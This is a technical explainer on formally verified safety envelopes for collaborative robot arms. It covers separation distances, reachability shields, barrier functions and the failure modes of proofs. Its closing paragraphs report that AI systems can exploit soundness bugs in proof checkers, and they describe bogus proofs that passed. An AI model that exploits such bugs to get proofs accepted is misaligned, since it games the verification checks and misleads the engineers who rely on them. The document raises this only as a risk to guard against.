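Finally, the employer needs exposure data showing how often people are within reach and how often each condition fails. University of York guidance describes the RECOLL project, which classified collaborative robots by their kinetic energy and by how often people need access during automatic operation. Frequency matters because the same robot can meet a target in one workplace and miss it in another.

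Thumm, Frei and colleagues put an upper bound of 9.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours on their camera system, just inside the range for performance level d. But in their test data, the person spent only 2.3 minutes per hour in the robot's workspace. If dangerous failures increase in proportion to that time, ten minutes per hour would raise the bound to about 41 per ten million hours, roughly four times the upper limit for level d. An assembler who shares a bench with a robot all day would probably spend more than ten minutes per hour in its workspace.

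Bajrami and colleagues collected such data by mounting a depth camera at each robot, tracking people over several shifts and projecting their positions onto a floor plan. The software also distinguished people working with the robot from passersby. In both places, workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone.

Their camera had no role in controlling the robot, so the camera's errors couldn't directly make the workplace less safe. This made the companies willing to install it. The errors can still make the workplace less safe indirectly if engineers use the recordings to calculate risk, because a camera that misses people will make the calculated risk too low.

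### Narrow or wide

A narrow operational design domain (ODD) permits a strong safety claim, but the robot may spend much of its day stopped because conditions fall outside the ODD. Widening the ODD lets the robot run in more situations, but the proof must then cover worse behaviour and the tests must sample more cases.

Weyns and Andersson's formal definition makes this compromise explicit by describing an ODD as a set of working points, each of which pairs a context with the usefulness the system provides there. In their example, a wireless sensor network can carry 30 data packets per second with little interference but only 10 with a lot. A bench arm that must allow for untrained visitors would similarly have to work more slowly.

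Passers-by create a related problem for the size of the protective field, the area in which a person's presence stops the robot. Bajrami and colleagues explain that a large field permits a higher speed, but more people walk into it by accident. With a small field there are fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. To compare the options, they replayed the recorded walking paths against each possible field and chose the one with the lowest cost:

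cost = c_s × λ + c_p × (1 − v/v_nom)

Here λ is the rate of stops, v the permitted speed and v_nom the robot's normal speed. The weights c_s and c_p convert stops and slow running into lost production time. In one workplace, the method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two workplaces. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from only two workplaces and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data unpublished.

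The recordings should influence only the choice among fields that are already safe. A rarely visited area still needs full protection, because the proof has to hold for anyone who walks there.

An employer can also combine several modes. Weyns and Andersson treat the overall ODD as the union of the regions that different configurations cover. For example, the bench arm could run at full speed beside the assembler and very slowly when a visitor approaches. Each mode would need its own evidence, and switching between modes would become another safety function.

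Weng and colleagues instead derive the ODD from driving data, by finding a region of states that the vehicle almost never leaves and that contains no collisions. This ensures that the claimed domain matches the evidence. But these regions can have up to 17 dimensions, such as the speeds and distances of surrounding road users, which makes them hard for an employer to turn into workplace rules.

Widening an ODD later may be difficult for organisational reasons. The companies that worked with Bajrami and colleagues hesitated to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German system integrators in which 66% said safety data would help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a robot already in operation. Employers should therefore collect exposure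 data before they set the ODD's width, if possible in a trial without the robot running.

### When every condition holds and the network still fails

ODD conditions describe a workplace in terms that people understand, such as light levels and the number of workers, but a neural network may be sensitive to something else. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that an ODD's limits don't always match the data limits that matter to a learned component. They add that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating domain.

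If the assembler's new gloves match the colour of the bench mat, the camera might miss a hand even though the light is correct and the assembler is alone. Conversely, the network might work perfectly in light that the ODD forbids.

One response is to translate workplace conditions into properties of the image. Dario and colleagues describe earlier work on aircraft landing that did this for a runway-detection network, using geometric parameters and the visual features people use to recognise a runway. An ODD for the bench could similarly require a minimum contrast between hand and background. This helps with the properties engineers think of, but a network can also fail on images in which all of those properties look ordinary.

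The statistical guarantee by Thumm, Frei and colleagues has a similar weakness. It requires new movements to be "exchangeable" with the movements used to calibrate the system, which roughly means that both come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. No attribute in an ODD can establish this, so the researchers add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, a type of runtime monitor.

The objection is sound against anyone who treats an ODD as proof that a network will work. An ODD is still useful because testers need to know which people, parts and lighting conditions to sample. The objection also matters less if the safety envelope uses a simpler sensor, such as a laser scanner, and the network controls only the task.

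### The bench arm's conditions

Suppose the employer drafts ten conditions and films ten shifts at the bench, with the arm switched off and the assembler doing the usual work. The invented results below illustrate what a vetted ODD would contain.

| Condition | Enforcement or monitoring | Result of ten shifts |
|---|---|---|
| One trained adult works at the bench | Badge reader unlocks the arm | Present 6.5 hours per shift; 200 reaches |
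| Nobody else has any part of the body within 2 m | Laser scanner stops the arm | 12 intrusions per shift |
| Hands move at no more than 2.0 m/s | Trays with raised edges; camera records speed | None of 2,000 reaches was faster |
| Light on the bench top is 500 to 1,000 lux | Fixed lamps, blinds and a light sensor | Too dark once, for 4 minutes |
| Nothing blocks the camera's view of the shared area | Storage elsewhere; camera checks markers on the bench | Boxes hid a marker 6 times |
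| Bench, fixture and trays stay in their mapped positions | Bolts; inspection before each shift | No movement |
| The arm uses the approved gripper and listed parts of up to 1 kg, without exposed edges or points | Inspection on delivery; load sensor in the wrist | No unlisted parts |
| The floor is dry and level | Non-slip mat; inspection before each shift | One oil spill |
| The arm can stop anywhere without keeping a hand trapped | Daily brake test; the assembler can push the stopped arm away | Separate stop tests at every surface |
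| The assembler is alert | None | None |

The condition about visitors causes little downtime. If each intrusion stops the arm for 15 seconds, 12 intrusions stop it for three minutes per shift. Beside a busy aisle, 400 intrusions would stop it for 100 minutes, and the employer would do better to move the aisle or add a slow mode.

Some of the monitoring has gaps. A badge doesn't confirm who is standing at the bench, and a small box could hide a hand without covering a marker. The employer could address these problems by letting the assembler log in at the bench and by placing the markers closer together.

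The data for the speed condition are good, but not nearly enough to support the safety claim by themselves. None of the 2,000 observed reaches exceeded 2.0 metres per second, so the employer can be 95% confident that at most about 1.5 reaches per thousand do. The claim for the bench arm permits one breach in 2.5 million reaches, which at that rate could include up to 3,750 fast ones. Most of these would probably miss the arm or meet it at a harmless speed, but further evidence is needed to show this.

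The last condition requires the assembler to be alert, but no employer can guarantee concentration through a whole shift. An eye tracker can record where somebody looks, but not whether that person is paying attention. Even if the test team used only rested volunteers, so that the condition matches an assumption behind the test results, it would mostly serve to blame the assembler after an accident.

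It should therefore come out of the ODD, and the claim has to cover tired and distracted people. The proof already covers their reaches as long as the hand stays within the speed limit, because it makes no assumption about attention. The tests need to add some reaches late in a night shift and others while the assembler is busy with something else.

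## Building the formally verified safety envelope

The bench arm must not touch the assembler's hand or forearm while moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and its operating conditions limit hand speed to 2.0 metres per second. Engineers turn these two limits into a safety envelope by calculating how close the hand may come before the arm must start braking. The simplest calculation ignores the fact that slow contact is allowed and requires the arm to stop before the hand can reach it.

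### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066 calls the smallest safe gap the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give its formula:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. If the person moves at a constant speed v_h, S_h equals v_h × (T_r + T_s), where T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts braking, which is v_r × T_r at robot speed v_r. S_s is the braking distance, which is v_r × T_s / 2 if the robot slows at a constant rate.

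The other terms are allowances. C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts the robot's position error at about 0.1 millimetres, which is small enough to ignore.

Suppose measurements on the installed bench arm show that it takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second, for a total of 0.4 seconds instead of the 0.3 first assumed. The allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

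| Contribution | Hand at 1.6 m/s | Hand at 2.0 m/s | Hand at 3.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand's travel in 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 0.80 m | 1.20 m |
| Arm's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 1.25 m | 1.65 m |

Most of the distance allows for the hand's movement, so it depends heavily on the assumed hand speed. The bench's operating conditions allow hands to move at 2.0 metres per second, so the proof needs 1.25 metres. A distance of 1.09 metres would be enough under ISO 13855, because both distances are well above half a metre. If a hand moved at 3 metres per second, 1.25 metres would be 0.40 metres too short.

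The proof must also use the worst-case reaction time. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe monitoring by external observer systems built into the workcell, so the sensor, its computer and the robot's controller can all add delay. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured this delay by flashing a light bulb in view of the camera and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because the software then had to go through most of its steps twice. They repeated the measurement for 300 seconds per algorithm. Longer delays may still occur over a year of use, so a proof also needs an upper limit derived from the hardware and software.

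A distance of 1.25 metres is hardly practical at a shared bench, where the assembler is nearly always closer. Slowing the arm helps only up to a point. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking force, it still needs 0.79 metres. Even if it barely moves, it needs 0.40 metres, because the assembler's hand covers 0.2 metres during the reaction time and the allowances add the rest.

Allowing slow contact helps more. If the arm only has to slow from 1 to 0.5 metres per second before the hand arrives, the distance falls to 0.91 metres. Below 0.5 metres per second, the arm can keep working at any distance if something else limits how hard the arm presses after contact.

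Himmelsbach and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 also lets engineers recalculate the distance from moment to moment, using the current speeds of the person and the robot. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, adds such a calculation for mobile applications.

### From a distance to reachable sets

A single separation distance is the same in all directions, although an arm moving away from a hand needs much less room than one moving toward it. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* therefore divides the separation distance into a space for the robot and a space for the person. The robot's space is the volume that the arm, its tool and its load could sweep through before stopping.

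These volumes are based on reachable sets, which contain every state or place a robot or person could reach within a given time, under stated limits. If the arm's volume and the person's volume don't overlap at any time before the arm stops, the moving arm can't hit the person.

Thumm and colleagues use this idea in SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis). They enclose each robot link and each human body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. A computer can check very quickly whether two capsules overlap, because they do so only if the distance between their centre lines is no greater than the sum of their radii.

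The capsules around the person grow with time. For example, a capsule with a radius of 5 centimetres might enclose the assembler's hand. With a measurement error of 2 centimetres and a hand speed of 2.0 metres per second, the capsule's radius has to be 47 centimetres after 0.2 seconds. The capsule has to include every place the hand could have reached, even though the hand will be in only a small part of that volume.

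Computers usually can't calculate the exact reachable set, so the shield uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. The larger set can make the arm stop unnecessarily, but it can't make the shield miss a possible contact. The shield also compares the capsules separately for each short time interval, so the arm may pass through a place that the hand could reach only later.

### Always having a safe way to stop

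SARA shield repeats the same steps in every control cycle, which lasted 6 milliseconds in the experiments on a real arm:

1. It plans one short step toward the goal that the task controller has set. This is the intended trajectory.
2. It adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
3. It calculates the capsules of the arm and the person for every time interval until the arm stands still.
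4. It checks every robot link against every body part in each interval.
5. If all the checks pass, the arm carries out the intended step. Otherwise it follows the failsafe trajectory from the last plan that passed.

The proof that the shield protects people indefinitely uses induction. It shows that the arm is safe at the start and that each safe step leads to another. The arm starts at rest, which Thumm and colleagues define as safe. If a new plan passes the check, the arm takes one step and can still use the braking part of that plan. If the plan fails, the arm follows the previous braking plan, which the shield has already checked to a standstill. In both cases, the arm starts the next cycle with a verified way to stop.

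The shield only needs to cover every permitted movement by the assembler until the arm has stopped. If the assembler moves away while the arm is braking, a new plan may pass the shield's check and the arm can continue.

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) used an earlier version of the shield with a task controller that learned by trial and error. In simulations with recorded human movements, the controller chose a new target about five times a second, while the shield ran about 250 checks a second. A hand can move 40 centimetres in a fifth of a second but only 8 millimetres between two checks, so a shield that had to approve each target for its full duration would reject many harmless movements. The shield also protected people during training, when the controller was still trying random movements.

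### Allowing contact, but limiting its energy

The 2022 shield stops the arm before any contact can occur. SARA shield also allows plans in which the arm and the person could touch, if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The energy limit depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part that hits it, and whether the contact could clamp the person.

The shield treats clamping as possible unless a check rules it out. A hand can't be clamped against the bench if it can't reach the bench in that interval, or if the gap between the arm and the bench stays wider than the hand. The shield can also rule out clamping if every point on the robot link is moving away from the bench. It must check every point because the nearest part of a rotating link can move away from the bench while the far end swings toward it. Similar checks cover clamping between two links of the arm.

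Several body parts can also be trapped together, for instance one hand on top of the other. If their capsules overlap, the shield treats them as a single body part, adds their thicknesses and uses the lowest of their energy limits.

The table shows the energy limits for a hand. The speeds in brackets are those at which the bench arm, with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, reaches each limit.

| Shape that hits the hand | Clamped hand | Free hand |
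|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.5 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.5 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.16 m/s) | 2.0 J (1.0 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.43 m/s) |
| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.67 m/s) |

For a clamped hand and a blunt arm, this gives almost the same speed as the bench arm's force limit. An exposed edge would lower the speed to a fifth of that.

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface, because they come from different sources. The blunt limits come from ISO and protect against pain, while the free-contact limits for sharper shapes come from experiments on cuts in animal skin. A wedge can hurt without cutting, so an employer who also wants to prevent pain should use the lower blunt-surface limit.

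The shield calculates the arm's energy by adding up the motion of all the joints that move a given link. Unlike earlier methods, which use the effective mass in one direction, this calculation doesn't require the direction of impact. This is useful because nobody can predict exactly where and at what angle a hand will meet the arm.

The published energy check compares the arm's energy with the limit only at the beginning and end of each interval, so it could miss a higher peak in between. A large peak is unlikely in such a short interval, but a complete proof should rule it out or add a margin for it.

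The shield also limits only the initial impact. Thumm and colleagues rely on a separate reaction to limit any sustained pressure. In their tests, this reaction used a force sensor and responded within 100 milliseconds. The bench arm would need a similar reaction to stay within the 140-newton limit that applies after the first half second of contact.

### How well SARA shield worked

To find out how much the shield slows a robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. The robot stood still during the recordings. The researchers then simulated an arm moving parts across the same table under seven safety methods. They measured how far the arm got along its planned path, as a percentage of the distance it would have covered with no safety method. The table gives the averages for a blunt gripper.

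| Method | Path covered | Computing time per check | Proved safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment, using reachable sets | 59.2% | 0.15 ms | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 0.22 ms | No |
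| Limit speed by effective mass | 83.4% | 1.00 ms | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 0.36 ms | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms | Yes |

Replacing the fixed zone with reachable sets produced the largest gain. Permitting low-energy contact added 23 percentage points, and distinguishing free contact from clamping added 10.

That last gain is a bit puzzling for a blunt gripper, because its energy limits are the same for free and clamped contact. The rule for several body parts may explain it. If the shield treats every contact as clamping, the face's much lower limit also applies to a hand near the face.

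The recordings couldn't capture how people behave around a moving robot, so the researchers also ran the shield on a real arm while somebody worked beside it. The arm covered 93.7% of its path with the shield, compared with 55.9% with the method that always stops before contact. This agrees well with the simulation, but the 30 simulated trials came from only six people, and five short laboratory tasks can't represent a whole shift.

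The researchers also measured contact forces by driving the arm against a device that imitates clamped body parts. They used four shapes and five body parts, and repeated each combination five times. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit, which is good evidence that the arm's brakes and energy calculation worked in those positions. The measurements don't test the detection of people, because the researchers gave the shield the body part's location.

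In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum 145 times, with pendulum masses from about 1 to 6 kilograms. The researchers calculated the energy transferred in each collision from how high the pendulum swung, and it was always below the limit. This doesn't prove their conclusion that the arm's own energy was also below the limit, because the pendulum can receive much less energy than the arm had. For instance, if the arm had an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms and hit the lightest pendulum in a perfectly elastic collision, it would transfer only about two thirds of its energy. The results do show that little enough energy reached the pendulum, which matters more for an injury than the energy that stayed in the arm.

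### Control barrier functions

SARA shield accepts or rejects a plan. A control barrier function instead adjusts each command just enough to keep the robot safe. Engineers first define a safety margin h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. They then require that

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly while it is large, but only ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. The margin can therefore never become negative if it starts out positive and the robot always has a command that meets the condition. A larger constant γ lets the robot react later and approach the boundary faster.

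For example, suppose the assembler's hand is still and the bench arm is moving toward it at 1 metre per second from 0.55 metres away. The arm needs 0.25 metres to stop, and the allowances take up 0.2, which leaves a margin of 0.10 metres. With γ at 9.65 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.965 metres per second. At constant speed it would shrink by 1 metre per second, so the arm has to slow down slightly, at about 0.09 metres per second squared. At the same speed, the arm would have to brake at 1.3 metres per second squared if the margin were 0.05 metres and at 2.5 if there were no margin left, both within the 3.3 its brakes can manage.

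Parma and colleagues, whose value of γ this example uses, built such a condition from the ISO 10218 rules for speed and separation monitoring. Their margin is the smallest distance they expect between the person and the robot during an emergency stop, minus a buffer of 0.25 metres. To predict that distance, they assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops. The distance can only be smallest at the beginning or end of a phase of the stop, or when the person and the robot move at the same speed, so the software has to check only a few moments.

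Five hundred times a second, the controller computes the joint accelerations that best follow the task while meeting the barrier condition and the motors' limits. It does this for 18 points on the person's body and several on the robot.

The controller that completed 994 laps in the simulation was fast but strayed from its path, and it reached only 63% of its target points. A second version could slow down along the path and had to stay within a set distance of it. It completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points, while the much slower conventional method reached all of them. For a robot that has to place parts in a fixture, the second version is the better compromise, although missing 7% of the points would still be a problem.

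Parma and colleagues say that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee holds only if a permitted command always exists, and at times in their own test on a real robot, none did. At those times the margin was negative and the arm was still moving toward the person, because the person had moved faster than predicted and the motors couldn't reverse the arm quickly enough. The arm braked and then retreated. The researchers suggest a larger buffer, which would probably help but would also slow the robot down.

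### Choosing between the two

The two methods are conservative in different ways. SARA shield assumes that a person could move in any direction at top speed, but limits the resulting caution by checking only the short time until the arm stops and by allowing gentle contact. Parma and colleagues use the person's measured movement, so the arm can keep going when somebody nearby is standing still, but the prediction can be wrong if the person suddenly changes direction. Replacing the fixed speed limit with a learned prediction has a similar drawback.

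The published figures are not enough to tell which method is more productive. The arm using SARA shield covered 93% of its path, and the second controller of Parma and colleagues maintained 81% of its planned speed. But the tests used different robots, tasks and people, and only SARA shield allowed contact.

Both methods are fast enough to run on an ordinary computer. SARA shield needed 0.41 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor. The barrier controller ran on a faster desktop processor and failed to find a solution within its 2 milliseconds in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. When this happens, the arm repeats its previous command, which is nearly always harmless for 2 milliseconds but isn't covered by the proof.

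Thumm and Althoff make the same criticism of an older safety layer for robots that learn, because the layer is safe only if its solver finds an exact answer in time. A shield with a stored braking plan can handle a late calculation better by treating it as a failed check and stopping the arm.

The methods also need different information. SARA shield needs the position of each body part, a map of the surfaces that could clamp someone, and energy limits for the tool. The barrier controller doesn't need the map or the energy limits, because it is meant to prevent contact, but it has to know how fast the person is moving and accelerating. Cameras are poor at measuring acceleration. If a camera takes 30 images a second and locates a wrist to within 1 centimetre, an acceleration calculated from three successive images could be wrong by as much as 36 metres per second squared. Software can smooth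 out much of this error, but smoothing adds to the reaction time.

For the bench arm, SARA shield is the better basis for a proof, because the assembler works close to surfaces that could trap a hand and because the arm always has a checked way to stop. A barrier function could still help in the task controller by slowing the arm smoothly before the shield had to intervene, and its errors there would reduce output but not safety.

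### Verifying the supervisor's software

The design in which a formally verified supervisor oversees an unverified controller predates learned controllers. *Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Safe, Real-Time Robot Path Planning* applies a version of it to a planner that guides a robot arm around obstacles, and reports tests in simulation and on a real arm in a pilot factory in Vienna.

With this pattern, safety depends on the supervisor's own software. The proofs for SARA shield cover equations, so typing a minus sign instead of a plus in the code could still make the arm dangerous. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) shows how engineers can verify parts of the program as well. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used framework that passes messages between a robot's programs. Its standard navigation software is useful but not formally verified.

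Their example is a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. A separate safety program must stop it immediately if it comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle. Benjumea and colleagues first wrote this rule in a restricted form of English, which a tool translated into logic:

G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula requires that whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually stops. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, to verify that the safety program obeys the formula.

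A second small program sits between the navigation software and the motors. It passes on speed commands until the safety program requests a stop, and then replaces them with zero. The researchers modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that a stop request always produces a zero command and that commands otherwise pass through unchanged. The proof is valuable because it covers the point where a faulty task controller could otherwise override the supervisor. But it applies to the Dafny model, not to the Python program that runs on the robot.

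The first proof doesn't guarantee that the robot physically stops in time. The rule requires it to stop "immediately", but the model checker can't handle exact times, so a robot that stopped an hour later would also satisfy the formula. At 0.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds uses up the whole 5 centimetres. The formula also relies on the safety program's record of whether the robot has stopped, which the program updates as soon as it sends the command, without checking the wheels.

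Unless the full code differs from the code printed in the paper, there is a more serious problem: the model checking never covered the situation the rule is meant for. In the printed code, the simulated environment sometimes signals that the robot has stopped but never that it is too close to an obstacle.

Benjumea and colleagues also tested the robot in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory, where they moved cones and barrels into its path. They report that it stopped every time, but don't say how many times they tried. In the simulation, the navigation software drove too close to obstacles so often that they had to adjust it, which is a good reason to have a supervisor.

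They also acknowledge that the navigation system and the supervisor shared a laser scanner and a computer, so a single fault could disable both. ROS's message handling and the operating system remained unverified. For a final version, they recommend separate computers and redundant sensors, possibly with a certified operating system or none.

The bench arm's supervisor would need a stricter rule, for instance that the braking command reaches the motors within 0.1 seconds of a hand coming too close. To prove that the arm meets this rule, engineers would have to find the longest time each part of the system can take, from the camera to the brakes. This is much easier if the supervisor is a short program on its own computer, because no other software can delay it.

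## Finding where the proof does not hold

Even with a correct proof, the assembler at the bench can be injured if one of the proof's assumptions is false or if the proof doesn't cover the harm, so an audit checks for both problems.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes three hazards to formal verification: engineers may misunderstand what the system has to do, they may translate correct requirements into logic wrongly or incompletely, and the tool that checks the proof may accept a false one. Rushby says that wrong requirements seem to cause most failures of safety-critical systems, but he doesn't rank them with the other hazards because they undermine the whole safety case. Among the others, he worries most about wrong translation, then about gaps in what the proof covers, and least about the tool.

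His ranking concerns software. A robot also has sensors, brakes and people around it, so it is more practical to sort the failures into five kinds:

- The sensors give a wrong picture of the scene.
- The arm or the person moves differently from the model.
- The specification leaves out a harm.
- The code or the proof tool contains an error.
- The envelope works, but it stops the robot so often that people bypass it.

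### A wrong picture of the scene

In October 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. One of its sensor units had sent false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and the flight computers acted on them. The designers hadn't allowed for that pattern of false readings, and Rushby cites the case as an example of software built to the wrong requirements.

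The safety rule that Benjumea and colleagues verified for their inspection robot applies only when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, so if the scanner misses a cone, the robot can hit it without breaking the rule. The robot's software also flattens the scanner's three-dimensional points into a two-dimensional scan, which may leave out an overhanging shelf. It uses the same scan to estimate the robot's movement and its position on the map, so one bad scan can corrupt both estimates.

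Engineers can recognise this kind of failure when two independent sensors disagree, or when a tracked hand makes an impossible jump. Suppose the bench camera takes 30 images a second and locates a hand to within 2 centimetres. A hand that obeys the limit of 2.0 metres per second can't appear to move more than about 11 centimetres between images. A larger jump means either the speed limit or the error limit is wrong.

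A constant error in the measured hand position causes no jump, so engineers also have to place a test hand at known positions and compare these with the measurements. They need to check the delay too, because a fast hand moves another 20 centimetres in every 0.1 seconds of unexpected delay.

### Wrong numbers for the arm or the person

Parma and colleagues encountered this failure on a real robot when a person moved faster than their controller had predicted. Older methods for limiting contact forces stopped the robot after detecting a collision from its motor currents. According to Thumm and colleagues, this reaction is too slow to reduce the first force peak much. Another method used the average effective mass over all possible directions of impact, which can't support a guarantee because the effective mass is higher in some directions.

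At the bench, small errors can have large effects. If worn brakes take 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3 to stop an arm moving at 1 metre per second, the protective separation distance grows from 1.25 to 1.50 metres. If the tissue over a knuckle is twice as stiff as assumed, the arm's highest permitted speed where it could clamp a hand falls from 0.5 to about 0.36 metres per second.

The timing of commands can also invalidate a model. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, notes that control barrier functions assume continuous observation and control, while real equipment receives commands at intervals and can drift between them. At 500 commands a second, a hand can move at most 4 millimetres between commands, which a small safety margin covers, but at 30 a second it can move almost 7 centimetres.

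A difference between predicted and measured motion is a sign that the proof may not hold. Engineers can compare the arm's stopping distance with the model's limit after every stop. If the distance keeps rising, they should look for wear or a heavier load before it reaches the limit.

### A harm that the specification leaves out

The bench arm's shield limits how fast and how hard the arm can hit someone, but it doesn't control when the gripper opens. A 1-kilogram part that falls half a metre onto a hand resting on the bench delivers about 4.9 joules, ten times the limit for a blow from the blunt arm. The arm could be still when the part falls, so every check would pass.

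Zanella and colleagues also ask how a stationary robot can remain safe if somebody suddenly runs into it. Its controller can do very little, and a proof about the arm's motion won't show that the employer needs to pad the arm or move it away from the aisle.

Verified software has had similar omissions. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, which keeps copies of a service consistent across several computers. Its specification didn't guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once, so a duplicated network message could make a request take effect twice without contradicting the proof. If a robot arm carried out the same 10-centimetre move command twice, it would move 20 centimetres.

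This kind of failure comes to light when someone is hurt, or nearly hurt, even though every check in the log passed. To find the omission earlier, Rushby recommends testing a specification with statements that should follow from it and others that should fail. For the bench arm, the check should reject a plan that moves an exposed blade toward a hand at 0.5 metres per second or opens the gripper above a hand. If it accepts either plan, the specification is missing a harm.

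Engineers can also introduce errors into the code on purpose. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes "blind spots" in specifications, where altered code passes the proof but fails ordinary tests. Its reviewers also found real defects in specifications, including some in published standards.

### Errors in the code and the proof tools

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet and two other formally verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and disturbed the network and file system while the programs ran. They found 16 bugs:

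| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi failed when a request arrived in several pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two bugs could let incorrect programs pass |
| Specification, including a test case | 2 | IronFleet's missing exactly-once guarantee |
| The proved protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of work |

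The last row is impressive because even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. An auditor can use the other rows to decide where to look. In the bench arm's supervisor, the connecting code would read the camera's messages and pass the stop command to the brakes. Chapar relied on every network message arriving, so a single lost message could leave a server with old data. If the supervisor did the same, a lost camera message could leave it using an old hand position.

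Evidence from cryptography shows a similar pattern, but it is disputed. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in CE Labs libraries, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. CE Labs wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) rejects that claim. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software and *Verification Theatre* is a preprint, so the count of four needs independent confirmation. In CE Labs' response, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) does agree that developers must document precisely what their proofs guarantee.

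Rushby ranks errors in the formal statements first, but both studies found more errors around the proof. This may be only because those errors are easier to find, since they often make a program crash, while a wrong formal statement can go unnoticed for years.

Fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, can expose gaps in what a proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026) quotes the result that 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the application code. Fuzzing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

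The program that runs can also differ from the one that engineers proved correct. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines a tool that translates code into a language suited to proofs, and reports that the translation can distort the code. The inspection robot's Dafny proof leaves a similar gap.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a practical method in which the developers recorded runs of their program and checked whether the formal specification allowed them. They considered this more systematic than comparing the specification and the code by hand. Some of the errors they corrected were only in the specification, and others were only in the code. Engineers at the bench could check the supervisor's logs against the formal model in the same way. If the model does not allow a run that happened, either the model or the program is wrong.

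Errors in the proof checker seem rarer. In 2009, Rushby knew of no false theorem that had passed a major tool and entered wider use. In July 2026, however, somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Openwall (2026), a computer-security site, reports that the core of the proof checker Lean accepted it, as did an independent checker. It took three days to identify the exploit. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the independent checker had a different bug from the core's, but a false proof could exploit both at once. Lean had fixed another bug in the core six days earlier.

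The software around a proof checker can also cause it to accept an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that was accepted because a compiled function returned a different result from its logical definition. A list of the proof's axioms showed that it relied on the compiler. Engineers should ask for such a list with any proof they receive.

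Engineers verifying a bench arm are unlikely to trigger these bugs by accident, since the exploits required deliberately crafted programs. The bugs matter more if engineers let AI systems write the proofs. Openwall quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", the core programs of proof checkers.

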